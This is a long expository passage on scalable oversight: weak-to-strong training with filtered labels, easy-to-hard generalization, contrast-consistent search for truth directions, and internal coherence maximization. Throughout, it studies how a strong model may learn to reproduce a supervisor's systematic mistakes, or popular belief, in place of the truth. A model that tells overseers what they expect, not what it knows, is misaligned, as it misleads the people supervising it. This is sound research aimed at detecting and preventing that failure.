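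The loss of data probably explains this. Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 examples with 80% accuracy, and the 1,000 labels it is most confident in are 98% accurate. Keeping only those removes 1,980 wrong labels but also 7,020 correct ones. A student that can average away much of the noise may lose more than it gains. Poor calibration doesn't explain the result, because the weak models' confidence typically matched how often they were right.

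In the example of the thousand claims, thresholding works only if the supervisor knows when it is guessing. If the supervisor gave the 400 hard claims a probability of 50%, the filter would remove them all and leave 600 correct labels. But the supervisor in the example is as confident about hard claims as about easy ones. If developers kept 200 of its labels, about 40 would be wrong, the same share as before, and those errors would still follow tone. People may well resemble this supervisor. The crowdworkers who missed more factual errors in assertive text presumably didn't feel unsure about those errors.

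### What a filter throws away

A weak supervisor tends to be confident on easy questions, so filtering by confidence also shifts the student's training data toward easy questions. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured this on mathematics problems. Their weak model attempted each problem ten times. They used its most common answer as the label and that answer's share of the ten attempts as the confidence.

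Raising the confidence threshold made the labels more accurate, but the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. The mix of topics also shifted. For example, the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.79% to 4.31%. As the threshold rose, the students first improved and then got worse.

Shi and colleagues' remedy has two stages:

1. Finetune the strong model on the supervisor's high-confidence answers.
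2. Have this finetuned student answer the discarded problems, keep the answers it gives consistently, and finetune the original strong model on both sets together.

They tested it with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 supervising the 70-billion version, and with a similar pair of DeepSeek models. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and MATH contains harder ones. The table gives PGR.

| Models and test | All weak labels | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
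|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 0.36 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

These gains look larger than they are. On GSM8K, the Llama supervisor scored 74.8% and the ceiling was 80.4%, so each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.18 to PGR. The figures also come from the best of several thresholds, and developers without correct labels would not know which one to choose. With the DeepSeek models on MATH, the first stage reached a PGR of 1.20 at one threshold and 0.76 at another on a test of 500 problems. On a test of 5,000 problems, its best PGR was 0.99.

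Relabelling seems to help here because it is selective. When Zhou and colleagues had a student relabel all its data, a second copy trained on the new labels did worse. Shi and colleagues let the student label only the examples the supervisor was unsure of, and then filtered its answers. With a threshold of 60% on GSM8K, accuracy after the first stage was 80.1%. Adding the student's filtered answers raised it to 81.5%, while adding them unfiltered lowered it to 78.8%.

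Asking a supervisor the same question ten times can show that it is guessing, but it won't catch consistent mistakes. A supervisor that always judges by tone will give the same answer all ten times, even when that answer is wrong.

### Learning which labels to trust

A more ambitious filter learns from examples when the supervisor is wrong. *Trust Functions* describes one that reads the supervisor's internal activations, because these may carry signs of a mistake that the stated confidence doesn't show. It works as follows:

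1. The weak supervisor answers questions from a dataset with known answers, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. For each answer, they record the activations in the supervisor's last layer at the final piece of text it wrote.
3. They train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict from these activations whether the answer was right.
4. The supervisor then labels new questions without known answers, and the trust function scores each label between 0 and 1.
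5. The strong student trains on the highest-scoring labels.

The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, competition mathematics and chess puzzles. For the first two, they trained the trust function on one dataset and used it to filter another. The table shows the accuracy (in %) of some of the students, all trained on equal numbers of examples.

| Task and models (billions of parameters) | Before training | Random weak labels | Most confident weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
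|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Knowledge, OLMo2, 1 to 13 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2, 1 to 13 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Trust filtering beat confidence filtering in all five rows, and in four of them it came close to or beat training on correct labels. In mathematics, though, random weak labels already produced most of the gain. With OLMo2 in chess, trust filtering still fell far short of training on correct labels.

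The filter can find correct labels even when they are rare. The Qwen3 supervisor solved only 6.9% of the chess puzzles, yet about 95% of the labels the filter kept were right. If the supervisor is right 7% of the time, finding 50,000 labels of that quality requires around 700,000 unlabelled puzzles.

Cleaner labels were only part of the benefit. Replacing the few wrong moves in the filtered chess data with the official solutions gave the largest student a score of 43.6%, slightly below the 44.1% it reached with the supervisor's moves. Some of the moves marked wrong were good alternatives, and 66.1% of them led to checkmate. Both scores were well above the 39.9% from correct labels on randomly chosen puzzles, so the choice of puzzles mattered more than the labels. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but this explains the gains only for the smaller students. Training on random puzzles with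 the same mix of difficulty helped the students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters but lowered the largest student's score from 38.1% to 35.9%.

The trust function also needs a reliable source of labels. In chess, its AUROC was 0.76 after training on 100 labelled examples, 0.84 after 1,000 and 0.96 after 50,000. It still worked on new datasets in the same format, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

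In the example of the thousand claims, developers need correct answers for some of the hard ones. If they have correct answers only for easy claims, the trust function will have no examples of a wrong label, because the supervisor makes no mistakes on those claims. With correct answers for some hard claims, it could learn that the supervisor's labels on such claims are right only half the time. It could not tell which half, because the supervisor has no idea which hard claims are true, so the best it could do is discard all 400 hard claims.

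In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) instead ask whether the student knows the answer. They train a classifier on questions with known answers to predict whether the strong model will get a question right. Where the classifier gives a probability above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Elsewhere it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 supervising a Qwen model of 14 billion parameters, the PGR on three question-answering datasets was:

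| Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| Selective labels | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

When the supervisor judges by tone, this method is more suitable than filtering. If the classifier detects that the student can judge hard claims, the student's answers will replace the supervisor's misleading labels on those claims. But developers train the classifier on questions with known answers, and they would need it most where the answers are unknown. Lang and colleagues report that it generalizes across tasks and levels of difficulty, including from science questions to mathematics.

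### Errors that get past the filter

Developers can use a small number of correct labels to limit how many wrong ones remain. Suppose they check $n$ labels that score above some threshold and find that a share $\hat r$ are wrong. *Trust Functions* uses a standard bound, which states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true share of errors is at most

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

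If 2 of 200 labels are wrong and $\delta$ is 0.05, the upper bound on the error rate is 9.7%. Developers can choose the lowest threshold that keeps this bound under a target. With a target of 10%, the method kept 16.1% of the labels, and the actual error rate stayed below the target. The bound applies to a threshold fixed in advance, so it becomes less reliable if developers try many thresholds and pick one.

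A low error rate is not enough if the remaining errors follow a pattern. Suppose a filter keeps all 600 easy claims and 40 hard ones, and the supervisor mislabels 20 of the hard ones because their tone misleads it. The labels are then 97% accurate. Copying the supervisor matches all 640 labels, while answering truthfully matches 620, so training still favours copying. The 20 errors would have done little harm if they had been scattered at random.

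The same applies to choosing a supervisor. A supervisor that is right on 900 of the thousand claims, but whose errors all come from judging by tone, can produce a student that is right 90% of the time, whereas one that is right on only 800, with random errors, can produce a student that is right on nearly everything.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* works this out exactly for a student that minimizes squared error and fits the labels as closely as its features allow. As with the misfit inequality, the student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and drops the rest. If $A$ is the error the student would make even with correct labels, then

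$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{inherited error}$$

The student beats its supervisor if it drops more than $A$ of the supervisor's error. In one example, supervisors with the same error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. These numbers would fit a student with $A = 2$ that inherits 1 of the 5 in the first case and 4 in the second.

Developers can't tell which case applies from unlabelled data, however much they have. The paper constructs two situations with the same inputs, the same two supervisors and the same students, so developers would see exactly the same data in both. Only the unknown correct answers differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels gives an error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other.

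Correct labels can be used to decide how much weight to give each supervisor, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how complex the student is. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ correct labels, the expected extra error from weighting the supervisors imperfectly is at most $v(m-1)/n$, where $v$ bounds the average squared size of a label. For five supervisors, 100 correct labels, and answers coded as +1 and −1, the bound is 0.04.

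Those labels have to cover the questions the supervisors get wrong. If a bias affects 1% of questions, a random sample of 100 will include none of the affected questions 37% of the time. The theory also covers only squared error and students that learn linearly, and all the paper's experiments use synthetic data. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction, but only 0.34 when they were structured.

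### Training on easy questions

Developers can avoid many of these problems by labelling only questions that people can judge reliably, and hoping the model behaves as well on harder ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2021) studied it in recurrent networks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal et al., 2024) and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu et al., 2024) made the case for it in language models, and the latter proposed it as a way to align models where people can't supervise them.

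Burns and colleagues had already run tests in 2023 using only correct labels. Their chess puzzles came from the website Lichess, which treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle, so a puzzle gains rating points when players fail to solve it. They finetuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300, and then tested them on puzzles of all ratings. For comparison, they tested the same models without finetuning and after finetuning on puzzles of every difficulty.

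Training on easy puzzles with correct labels worked well on average. Even models trained only on puzzles rated up to 800 clearly beat models with no finetuning, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, however, the finetuned models did no better than before, or slightly worse.

The language tasks had no difficulty ratings, so the team rated each question by the smallest model that answered it correctly along with every larger model. For example, if only the second-smallest of four models gets a question wrong, the third-smallest sets its difficulty. The team then trained models on questions below different difficulty cutoffs, using the same number of questions for each cutoff. Accuracy generally rose with the cutoff, so training only on easy questions tends to lower accuracy even when the labels are perfect. Large models trained on easy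 questions still often did well.

Both measures of difficulty depend on knowing who answered a question correctly, so neither would be available for questions that nobody can answer. In a third test, Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which question in a pair was easier. Students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% generalized very well, but the team warns that noisy difficulty scores may have made the results look better. GPT-4 also tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may have made them easier for small models.

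Later work on filtering is also relevant, because a filter that removes doubtful labels mostly leaves easy questions. Shi and colleagues found that students got worse when too few hard problems remained, and *Trust Functions* found that an easier mix of puzzles didn't help large students. But both studies trained on labels from a weak supervisor, so their results don't show how well students would have done if trained on easy questions with perfect labels.

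### Six hundred correct labels

If developers label only the 600 easy claims, answering truthfully and following the supervisor's rule (judging easy claims by truth and hard ones by tone) fit the labels equally well, as in the guarded vault example. Which one the student learns then depends on its own bias.

Training on easy claims can rule out some of the other rules a student might learn, such as judging a claim by whether it sounds expert. Suppose there are 300 true and 300 false claims, and half of each group sounds expert. A student that judged by tone would match only 300 of the 600 labels, so the labels teach it to judge by content whenever it can. If 270 of the true claims and only 30 of the false ones sounded expert, judging by tone would match 540 labels, and the student might learn to do that first. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing easy examples in which the cues they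 are worried about are unrelated to the answer.

The remaining rule is the combined one, and nothing in the easy labels teaches a student to fall back on tone. A student could apply that rule to hard claims only if it already had some idea of which claims the supervisor would find hard and how the supervisor would label them. Imitation saliency makes this more likely when the supervisors are people, so experiments with small models as supervisors may make easy-to-hard training look safer than it would be with human supervisors.

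The chess results don't show which of the two a model learns. An ordinary player would usually find the best move on easy puzzles but often miss it on hard ones. The finetuned models may have failed to improve on hard puzzles because they had learned to play like an ordinary player, or just because easy puzzles don't bring out the skills that hard ones need. Researchers could find out by checking whether the models' wrong moves on hard puzzles are the ones ordinary players tend to choose, and whether finetuning on easy puzzles makes those moves more common.

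Someone also has to decide which questions are easy. A supervisor who is fooled by tone may mistake an expert-sounding falsehood for an easy case and include it in the training data. If 20 such claims got in among the 600, copying the supervisor would again fit the labels better than answering truthfully. Choosing easy questions therefore has the same weakness as confidence thresholding, unless developers judge difficulty by something other than how sure people feel, such as how often people's past answers to similar questions were right.

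## Finding a truth direction without labels

Filtering labels and choosing easy questions both require someone to know which labels to trust. In December 2022, a year before OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels and so cannot pick up a supervisor's labeling mistakes. CCS leaves the language model unchanged and searches its activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. But a model pretrained on human writing also represents what people believe, and CCS might find a direction for that instead.

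### How the search works

CCS answers yes-or-no questions as follows:

1. Write each question out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two texts form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true.
2. Have the model read both texts, and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".
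4. Apply a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true.
5. Adjust the probe until its probabilities are as consistent and confident as possible.

Step 3, normalization, is necessary because the two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in whether they are true. Without it, the probe could just detect the last word. Subtracting the averages removes the difference in the last word but keeps the difference in truth, as long as "Yes" is the right answer about as often as "No".

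If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of $p^+$ and the "No" text $p^-$, the loss for one question is

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term measures consistency and the second confidence. Take the question "Does the Danube flow into the Black Sea?", to which the answer is yes:

| $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
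|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The loss needs both terms because a probe could satisfy the consistency term alone by giving both texts 0.5, which is useless, or the confidence term alone by giving both a low probability. After training, the answer to a question is yes if the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ is above one half.

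The first and last rows have the same loss, although the last probe is confidently wrong. Minimizing the loss can find a direction that separates true from false, but it can't determine which side is true. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored each probe with either side treated as true and kept the higher accuracy. This uses correct labels, though only to make one choice per test set. It also slightly inflates the scores of bad probes, since one that guessed at random on 400 questions would score about 52% on average.

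A probe that separates true statements from false ones doesn't show which side is which, but there is a way to tell without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The side where the joined statement falls is the false side. This works only if the model evaluates joined statements correctly. A feature for the supervisor's beliefs would also pass the test, provided the supervisor understands "and".

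### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, covering sentiment, topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared CCS with each model's own answers, after shifting the cutoff so that the model gave both answers equally often. They also trained a linear probe on correct labels as a ceiling. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | Probe trained on correct labels |
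|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Average without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average excludes T0 because it had already trained on nine of the ten datasets. On the other five models, CCS closed about a quarter of the gap in accuracy between the models' own answers and the ceiling, and most of the gain came from GPT-J and T5. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as that of the models' own answers.

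The direction CCS found often worked on other tasks. Probes trained only on an Amazon review sentiment task averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. This would be hard to explain if the probes had learned only quirks of one dataset.

For the misleading prompts, Burns and colleagues put several questions with absurd answers before each real question, for instance that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped the model would imitate the false answers while its activations still held the right one. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

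This is weaker evidence than it looks. The prefix had little effect on the other models. It also had a similar effect when the answers in it were correct, so it may have confused UnifiedQA rather than made it imitate falsehoods. CCS stayed accurate on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on activations from the decoder, which produces the answer. Unlike a supervisor with a systematic bias, a nonsensical prefix doesn't suggest any particular wrong answer to the question that follows, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether CCS would follow such a supervisor.

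Burns and colleagues also found the direction by a simpler method. They took the difference between the two activations in each pair and used the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component). This gave 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. They concluded that truth is a salient feature. Since the most salient feature did nearly as well as the most consistent one, the consistency requirement may contribute very little.

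### Every labelling can satisfy the loss

Suppose one of the thousand claims is hard, true and plainly worded, so the supervisor marks it false. A probe that tracks the truth might give the "Yes" text 0.98 and the "No" text 0.02. The consistency term is then 0 and the confidence term is $0.02^2$, for a loss of 0.0004. A probe that tracks what the supervisor would say gives 0.02 and 0.98, and its loss is also 0.0004. If both probes are equally sure throughout, they have the same loss on every claim but give different answers on 200 of them.

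A probe for tone alone, such as "sounds expert", would not satisfy the CCS loss, because both texts in a pair contain the same claim in the same words and would get the same probability. The feature that satisfies the loss is whether the answer at the end matches the supervisor's verdict. CCS can find this feature only if the model represents the combination of answer and verdict.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any way of sorting the questions into two groups can reach the lowest possible loss. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The consistency term is then $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$, and the confidence term is 0 because either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0. A thousand questions can be sorted in $2^{1000}$ ways, and the loss does not favor the correct one.

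Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing each probability $p$ on those questions with $1 - p$ gives a new probe with the opposite answers on them and the same loss. This requires a small correction to the confidence term, which originally rewarded probabilities near 0 but not near 1. For example, if a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the switch changes them to 0.1 and 0.8, and the original term changes from $0.2^2$ to $0.1^2$. Farquhar and colleagues instead square the smallest distance from either probability to 0 or 1, which gives $0.1^2$ in both cases.

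The theorems concern what a probe could output, not what a linear probe on a real model's activations will learn. Most of the $2^{1000}$ labellings correspond to nothing the model represents, and a linear probe could at best memorize them. Burns and colleagues claimed only that few features inside a language model are consistent in the way truth is, which the theorems don't contradict. But the theorems do show that a low loss is not evidence that the probe has found the truth. The feature CCS finds depends on which is easiest for the probe to learn.

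### Random words and a character's opinions

To see which features are easiest to find in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the prompts. They tested CCS, the top principal component, and k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters, on T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They trained each probe 50 times from different random starting points.

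In one experiment, the task was to tell whether a film review was positive. The team added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. With Chinchilla, all three methods identified the sentiment well on unmodified prompts, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) on the modified ones. The top principal component and k-means separated the modified prompts by the added word instead. Many of the 50 CCS probes predicted the word with 100% accuracy, but others did not, depending on their random starting points.

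Real data is unlikely to contain a feature like that, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her verdict on the review, which the team chose at random. The methods accurately predicted Alice's verdict but not the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and the original T5, but the team used five for the instruction-following model. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her verdict matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than Alice's opinion as such.

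In the experiment closest to a supervisor with a systematic error, Alice had a bias whose effect on her answers had to be inferred. She classified texts by topic, and examples in the prompt included the explanation that she disliked capitalism and would never choose "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on those texts but were accurate on the others. The other two methods mostly still gave the right answer.

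Like the supervisor in the thousand claims, Alice is reliable on one group and predictably wrong on another. But each text in a contrast pair ended with a statement that Alice gives a particular answer, such as "Choice 1". When the text is about a company, the true statement is the one in which she gives the wrong answer. So a probe that tracked literal truth could produce the result the experiment counts as a failure.

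All three experiments added a prominent feature on purpose, and in the first two it split the data exactly in half. Farquhar and colleagues argue that ordinary data will often contain such a feature too, because a model predicts internet text better if it represents the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. This is their reply to Burns's suggestion that only a handful of truth-like features exist. In a post about the paper, five of them gave a probability of over 95% that CCS will not directly help with alignment strategies, and 70% that consistency-based methods in general will not.

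### Removing distractions by clustering

The banana result is puzzling because both texts in a pair end in the same random word, so anything that depends only on the word should cancel when the probe compares them. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains the result by how models represent combinations of features. A model may have a separate direction for a combination of two features, such as whether exactly one of "the answer is positive" and "the word is Banana" is true.

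Suppose that along one direction, the "positive" text scores 3 higher than the "negative" text when the prompt ends in "Banana", but only 1 higher when it ends in "Shed". Normalizing over the whole dataset removes the average difference of 2. This leaves +1 for every "Banana" prompt and −1 for every "Shed" prompt, so the direction perfectly detects the random word. Normalizing the two groups separately would subtract 3 from the "Banana" differences and 1 from the "Shed" differences, leaving zero for both.

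The same analysis explains why CCS and the top principal component make similar predictions. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. Normalization makes both average 0, so the variance of their difference is

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from 0, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when $X$ and $Y$ fall on opposite sides of 0, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, even if it has nothing to do with truth.

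Laurito and colleagues' remedy, cluster normalization, groups similar prompts and normalizes each group separately. They average the two activations in each pair and cluster these averages. Each pair contains one true text and one false one, so the averages should carry little information about which answer is right, and the clustering should pick up only other features. They then train an ordinary unsupervised probe. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the accuracies were:

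| Experiment | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Probe with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Clustering recovered much of the accuracy lost to random words. With Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but hardly changed the other method. Laurito and colleagues also found that the distractions had weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Alice's opinion often misled probes on models other than Mistral, though less strongly. On Mistral, only a few CCS probes learned her opinion, and the rest of the low accuracy came from probes that had learned neither her opinion nor the sentiment. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce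 the topic-classification result on three models, because CCS was accurate on them with either kind of normalization.

Cluster normalization could remove the supervisor's bias in the thousand claims, but only if the clusters grouped the right claims together. In a cluster of hard, expert-sounding claims, the supervisor always says "true", so its verdict is constant and normalization removes it. Half of those claims are really true, so the difference between true and false claims survives. If the clusters separated claims by tone but mixed easy and hard ones, the verdict would still vary within each cluster and some of the bias would remain. If nearly every claim in a cluster were true, normalization would remove the truth signal along with the distracting feature.

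Later evidence for cluster normalization is less encouraging. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used school math problems with two proposed solutions. Each prompt also gave a professor's answer, which matched one of the two at random. Cluster normalization did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal-component method. The results may differ because Alice's opinion was always one of the same two words, which makes prompts easy to group, while the professor's answer was a different number each time.

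Clustering also doesn't help a probe tell the model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. Laurito and colleagues tested this on a dataset of claims that includes common misconceptions. One version of the prompt began by saying that a Professor Smith had been told to research each claim carefully and avoid popular myths. CCS scored 0.66 without this text and 0.76 with it, and clustering changed neither score by more than 0.01. A probe trained on correct labels scored 0.81 both times, so the added text seems to have affected how prominent the answers were.

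### Whether the direction carries over

CCS can work only if some direction separates true from false. Most research on such directions trains probes with correct labels. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which Laurito and colleagues cite among the supervised work, examines linear structure in how language models represent true and false statements. Even when such a direction exists, CCS may not find it. When Farquhar and colleagues had T5 classify topics, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance, although a probe trained with labels solved the task. This comparison slightly favors the supervised probe, because they measured its accuracy on its own training data.

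A truth direction is of limited use if it works on only one kind of sentence. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" might learn only that the two names often occur together, and it would then also accept "Paris is not in France". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes carry over to other kinds of sentences. On Mistral, they carried over to negated statements on four topics but barely on a fifth, a collection of general facts. They also carried over from simple statements to statements joined by "and" and "or", which gives some support to the method for resolving the sign ambiguity. Probes were more accurate on more capable models.

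A question's difficulty seems to matter more than its grammar. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts and applied them to tasks of increasing difficulty. The probes worked well on other questions that only require recalling a fact. They were much less accurate on most tasks that involve counting facts, and their accuracy fell rapidly on arithmetic with more than one operation.

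Burns and colleagues had anticipated a limit of this kind. CCS works only if the model can judge a statement and actually does so while reading it. A model that could solve a long sum by working through it may not have the answer in its activations by the end of the sentence. This is a serious restriction, because the questions people most need help with are probably more like long sums than like recalling capital cities. The restriction would not produce systematic errors by itself, but if the model hasn't worked out the truth and does have an idea of what people would say, that idea may be the only feature CCS can find.

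### What an accurate probe has found

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that CCS sometimes learns features with no correlation to truth, and argued that the consistency properties of knowledge can't guarantee that a probe has identified truth. High accuracy doesn't show that a probe has found truth either, because many other properties coincide with truth on ordinary test questions, such as being the kind of sentence that appears in encyclopedias or being what an educated person would say.

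Correct labels on some of the 200 claims that the supervisor gets wrong would show whether a probe tracks the truth or the supervisor's verdict. But a probe that did well on them could still be tracking the opinion of people better informed than the supervisor. Ruling out each further alternative requires another set of claims on which that alternative differs from the truth. Farquhar and colleagues add that researchers have no well-defined way to establish what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows.

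A probe that tracks what well-informed people believe, rather than what the model knows, would still correct a supervisor who judges by tone, since such people would not make that mistake. But it would fail on questions where the model knows more than anybody, and tests on questions with known answers could not reveal the difference directly. Researchers can, however, test whether a probe follows the truth when a model's task calls for representing something else. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) did this with models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts, and found that the models still represented the right answers in those contexts.

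## Unsupervised elicitation by internal coherence

Contrast-consistent search tests each question separately, so a probe can satisfy it by sorting the questions in any way. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (June 2025, revised January 2026), Wen, Ankner and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, proposed testing all the answers together. They called their method internal coherence maximization (ICM).

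ICM searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which a pretrained model can easily predict each label from the others. Finetuning the model on those labels teaches it to answer new questions in the same way. People supply the questions and a short description of the task but no labels, so the model has no supervisor's mistakes to copy. The labels follow whichever concept makes them easiest to predict from one another, which might be truth or common belief.

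### Scoring a set of labels

ICM relies on few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains some labelled examples and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. To score a labelled set $D$, the algorithm takes each claim $x_i$ in turn, puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the label $y_i$. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the set's mutual predictability:

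$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims in } D\big)$$

Labels that follow a single idea the model understands help to predict one another, so they score well. But so does marking every claim "true". ICM therefore also counts contradictions between labels, using simple rules. For example, two solutions to the same math problem can't both be right if their final answers differ, and reply A can't be better than reply B if B is better than A. If $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions, the full score is

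$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

where the weight $\alpha$ is usually 50.

The following example uses invented probabilities. It compares three ways of labelling five claims.

| Claim | The truth | Popular belief | Everything true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A goldfish forgets everything within seconds | false | true | true |
| 2. A goldfish can remember things for months | true | false | true |
| 3. Lightning never strikes the same place twice | false | true | true |
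| 4. Lightning often strikes the same tower again | true | false | true |
| 5. Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain | true | true | true |
| *Probability of each label, given the others* | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| *Contradictory pairs* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *Score* | −26.3 | −26.3 | −30.3 |

The last column loses four points because the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. Labels with no pattern, which the model could predict only half the time, would score −173. The score therefore clearly separates coherent labellings from incoherent ones, but it gives the truth and popular belief the same value, because a model pretrained on human writing has learned these myths well enough to continue either pattern.

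Contradictions lower the score only slightly at this weighting. If the model gave each label in the last column a probability of 0.92, that column would score best of the three, at −24.8. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions. Their search also repairs contradictions directly.

### How the search works

There are far too many possible labellings for ICM to try them all, so it builds up a labelled set step by step:

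1. Choose a few claims, usually eight, and label them at random.
2. Draw another claim, favouring those with a logical connection to claims that already have labels. The search can also draw a claim it has labelled before, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable, given all the others.
4. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent combination for the two claims and pick the one with the highest score.
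5. Keep the new set if its score is higher than the old one's. If the score has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep the new set with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls as the search goes on.

Suppose the search starts with claims 1 and 5, both marked true at random. The model gives these labels probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, for a score of −63.6. The search then draws claim 2 and marks it true, which contradicts claim 1. The consistent options are to mark either claim true and the other false, or both false. If the model finds "claim 1 false, claim 2 true" most probable alongside claim 5, the probabilities of the three labels might become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85. The score rises to −30.4, so the search keeps the change, which corrects the wrong random label on claim 1. But if the model had found labels that match popular belief more probable, the search would have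 marked claim 2 false and gone on to fill in the middle column.

The acceptance rule also favours easy claims. Every label has a probability below 1, so adding a label lowers the score unless it makes the others more predictable. A label with a probability of 0.99 lowers it by half a point, and one with a probability of 0.6 lowers it by more than 25. With the paper's settings, the temperature falls from 10 to about 1.8 after a hundred steps. If nothing else changed, the search would then keep the 0.99 label about three times in four and the 0.6 label almost never. It should therefore collect the claims with the most probable labels first, and use them as examples for the harder ones.

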